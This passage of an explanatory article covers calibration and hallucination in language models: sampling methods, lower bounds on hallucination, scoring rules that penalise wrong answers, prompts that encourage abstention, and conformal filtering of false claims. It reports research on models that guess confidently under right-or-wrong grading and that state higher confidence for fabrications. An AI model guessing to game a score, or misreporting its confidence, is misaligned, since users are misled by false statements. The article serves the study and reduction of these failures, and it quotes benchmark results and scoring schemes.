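Computing Z is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Karan and Du avoid computing it by repeatedly rewriting a text from a random point onward and accepting or rejecting each new version according to the relative probabilities of the old and new versions. This eventually reaches the right distribution, but the number of rewrites needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) instead fine-tunes a model to approximate the adjusted distribution.

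Sharpening whole texts too much also causes problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to a small base model with T = 0.25, to improve its reasoning rather than to calibrate it. Accuracy on 90 older problems from a mathematics competition was 10%, the same as with ordinary sampling. The share of replies that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1% over all 120 problems tested.

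### An efficient procedure in theory

Cao and colleagues prove that calibration without higher log loss doesn't require a sum over all texts, provided that a model can learn to predict future entropy. Let H be the total entropy of the rest of the text if a given token comes next. Their procedure changes the token's probability p to

p^(1 + w) · exp(−w · H),

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With a positive weight w, this lowers the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to incoherent text. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with future entropies of 12 and 10. With w = 0.1, the first token's probability falls to 0.56. Raising the probabilities to the power 1.1 without considering the future would increase it to 0.61.

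The procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position, it chooses the w that minimises log loss on human text, then trains predictors of the entropy from that position onwards for use at the previous position. The proof assumes that an efficient algorithm can train these predictors from noisy examples and that they are accurate on new human text. If each predictor is off by at most δ on average, the gap per token is at most about 2δ, plus a small term for imperfect choices of w.

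That is a demanding assumption. In a 1,000-token text with a surprise of 3 per token, future entropy near the beginning is about 3,000, and the predictors would have to be accurate to within 0.05 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 per token. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, or 50 million in this example. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that text can be stable without losing variety.

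A cruder version that looks only one token ahead is practical. When Braverman and colleagues used it on an older recurrent network, the perplexity of the long texts the network generated fell by almost 20 points.

### Assistants

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, also reduces entropy but raises log loss. Cao and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models, and the largest ended up with entropy below their log loss. This helps explain how assistants write long, coherent replies even though their base models drift. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning seemed to increase calibration error, though the researchers suspect a fault in how they converted its text into tokens.

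Yang and colleagues found that post-training typically reduced the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five. Assistants therefore depend less on truncated sampling. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped using top-p sampling, the base version of Llama 3 70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% accuracy on science and mathematics questions, while the assistant version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

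Entropy below log loss is clearly a fault in an assistant meant to continue Wikipedia articles and stories as people would. For most other uses, the distribution of human continuations is the wrong target, so the gap alone doesn't show that an assistant's answers are too narrow.

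## Does calibration stop a language model from stating falsehoods?

Even a base model that matched human text closely and never drifted would make things up. "Calibrated" can mean that the model writes each statement about as often as people do, or that its confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right, and neither kind of calibration prevents falsehoods by itself.

Suppose a model has to complete a sentence that gives a local councillor's birthday, and the birthday appears nowhere in its training data. People who write such sentences include a date, so a model that imitates them does too, and is wrong about 364 times out of 365. Its confidence could still be calibrated if it gave the date a probability of 1/365. But that would prevent the falsehood only if the model, or a program around it, withheld the date because the confidence was low.

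### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often a model that imitates text must hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. They assume a simplified world:

- The training documents are independent samples from a source that never changes. Each contains at most one fact, and none contains an error.
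- The model writes without a prompt.
- The facts follow no pattern, like what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. After training, all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true.
- False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.

Let p(y) be the probability of statement y in text from the source, and g(y) the probability that the model generates it. The model is calibrated if, for every z, the statements with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z. Miscalibration is half the sum, over all statements, of the gap between g(y) and the average p in that statement's group. With a probability of at least 99%,

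hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and M is the share of them whose fact appears in no other document.

Suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 of them with a fact found nowhere else, and a million false statements for every true one. The argument has three steps:

1. About 20% of new text from the source will state facts missing from the training data. To see why, take one document out of the training set. Its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once, which is the case for 20% of the documents. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
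2. A calibrated model must also give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Calibration allows it to even out probabilities within a group, but the seen statements are too few to absorb much of the 20%.
3. Nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods, because the model can't tell which unseen statements are true and only about one in a million is.

The last two terms of the formula are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.05, this lower bound falls to 14%.

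The lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala construct an almost perfectly calibrated model that hallucinates at most 20% of the time. The model spreads 20% of its probability evenly over the unseen statements and 80% over the seen ones. A model that only repeats its training documents never states a falsehood, but its miscalibration is about 0.2 and its log loss on new text is infinite.

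Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that choose each word or name based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the theorem allows a hallucination rate so far below the share of facts seen once.

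Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could cut hallucination by up to 40%. The repetition miscalibrated the models by moving probability towards facts they had already learned. Miscalibration that put too much probability on unseen statements would instead increase hallucination.

### Facts and models outside the theorem

Many facts don't fit these assumptions. Training data repeats the capitals of countries many times, and arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about either. It also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models invent references because they lack the capacity to store all the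 real ones, in which case looking references up in a database would help.

A model can also avoid the limit by abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates human text very poorly. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

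Avoiding falsehoods may therefore require output that no longer matches the training text, but it doesn't require inaccurate confidence. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training as an example of the trade-off their theory suggests, but they note that the measurement came from a multiple-choice test. A model can choose the same answers on such a test and report accurate probabilities for them, so the theorem doesn't show that post-trained models must be overconfident.

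A different argument that falsehoods are inevitable comes from the theory of computation. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and define the "true" answer to each question to contradict one model on the list, so that every model is wrong about something. The proof gives no estimate of how often a model errs on questions people ask, and it counts "I don't know" as an error. A second proof concerns whether a computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can decide in every case, but it considers only models that must answer yes or no.

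### From writing text to judging it

The 2025 paper extends the statistical argument to models that receive prompts and may abstain. It does this by using a language model as a judge of whether texts are valid. In the version without prompts, half of the test texts are valid ones from the training source, and half are random picks from a set of E possible errors. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If there are V valid texts in all,

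share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 · (share of test texts it misjudges) − V/E − δ.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately:

- If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2E) of the test. The model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
- If the judge rejects valid texts that make up a share r of real text, they account for r/2 of the test. Low-probability texts must then also make up about r of the model's own output, give or take δ. At most V/E of that output can be valid, because each of these texts has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest consists of errors.

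For example, suppose that 20% of real text consists of facts the model couldn't have learned, and that the model gives each of them a very low probability. The judge wrongly rejects all of them, and they make up 10% of the test, so about 20% of the model's output is false.

δ measures a weak form of calibration. It is the difference between the share of real text to which the model gives a probability above 1/E and the share of the model's own output above that threshold. If the shares are 80% and 83%, δ is 0.03. Even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. Pre-training should keep δ small, because if δ were large, the same kind of reweighting as for semantic confidence would lower log loss.

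This version also gives a useful lower limit for birthdays, which the 99% formula of 2024 does not. A birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term of the 2024 formula is 300/364, or 0.82, and the limit drops below zero. In this version, the corresponding term is only 2/364. Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples that each give someone's birthday, and 20% of them concern people who appear only once. The model's hallucination rate is then at least 18% minus δ.

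The argument covers errors caused by poor models as well as those caused by missing facts. A model that predicts from only the last two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If sentences about women and men are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

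They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to score the reply as follows:

- 1 for a right answer,
- 0 for abstaining, and
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
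|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain and one that is 80% sure should answer. For any threshold t, giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives. If a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 equals half of RLCR's reward plus a constant. RLCR's reward includes a Brier penalty.

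Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A tester can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

Search tools can let a model read a fact it hasn't seen before, but they don't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing. There are also practical objections, some of which the researchers raise themselves. Users rarely state a threshold, and three grades leave no room for a hedged or partly correct reply. The review of tests shows that right-or-wrong grading is common, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination this grading causes.

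### Do models respond to stated penalties?

A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the scoring on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. It compares four commercial models with and without a check in which each model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the average scores.

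| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

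The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, although it reduces errors. With a penalty of 1, it raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the penalty. The small gains in the fourth column come from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty raised all four models' scores even without the check, so the models adjusted, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

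Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a similar approach on questions about little-known facts. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering scores higher on average only if the chance of being right is above 70%. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it principles such as telling the truth. Whenever the model abstained, they then made it guess, to find out whether it would have been wrong.

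| Method with GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 35.5% |
| Keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% |

With the I-CALM prompt, the model abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was truly above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong. A cut-off on stated confidence worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini, but the prompt's abstentions were better targeted on average across three models. Simply allowing models to abstain was unreliable, since Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under that instruction.

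Abstention can only work if a model's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of four families of open models was higher for fabrications than for correct answers. AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a confidence threshold would have removed right answers first. Most other studies found values above 0.5, and the paper's result may depend on the questions it used.

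### Deleting claims until few replies contain an error

Conformal methods offer a different kind of guarantee, which holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply them to replies that make several claims. To keep the chance that a reply contains any false claim at or below α, a developer takes five steps:

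1. Collect n prompts like those expected in use, split the model's replies into claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, such as the share of other sampled replies that support it.
3. For each reply, record the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. Deleting all claims up to that score would leave only true ones.
4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
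5. In every new reply, delete the claims that score at or below the cutoff.

With 99 labelled replies and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.8, and a new reply makes four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The program keeps the first two. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the highest score of a false claim in its reply is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 labelled scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff, in which case the program deletes every false claim.

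The method needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled replies, where α is the error limit. That is nine replies for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the program has to delete everything to keep the guarantee, since an empty reply counts as free of errors. The guarantee still holds if the scores are uninformative, but the program then deletes more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto obtained guarantees of 80 to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

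The guarantee applies to the average over prompts and possible sets of labelled replies. With one particular set of 99, the actual success rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Differences between prompts can be much larger, so the guarantee can hold overall but be useless to some users. For example, if nine out of ten users ask about famous people and always get correct filtered replies, the 90% guarantee holds even if the tenth asks about an obscure person and always gets at least one false claim.

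*Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses this by making the guarantee hold within chosen groups of prompts. It also lets the guaranteed level vary between prompts, so the filter doesn't have to delete nearly everything from a difficult reply. Each group still needs enough labelled replies, and the guarantee still holds only on average over the replies in a group.
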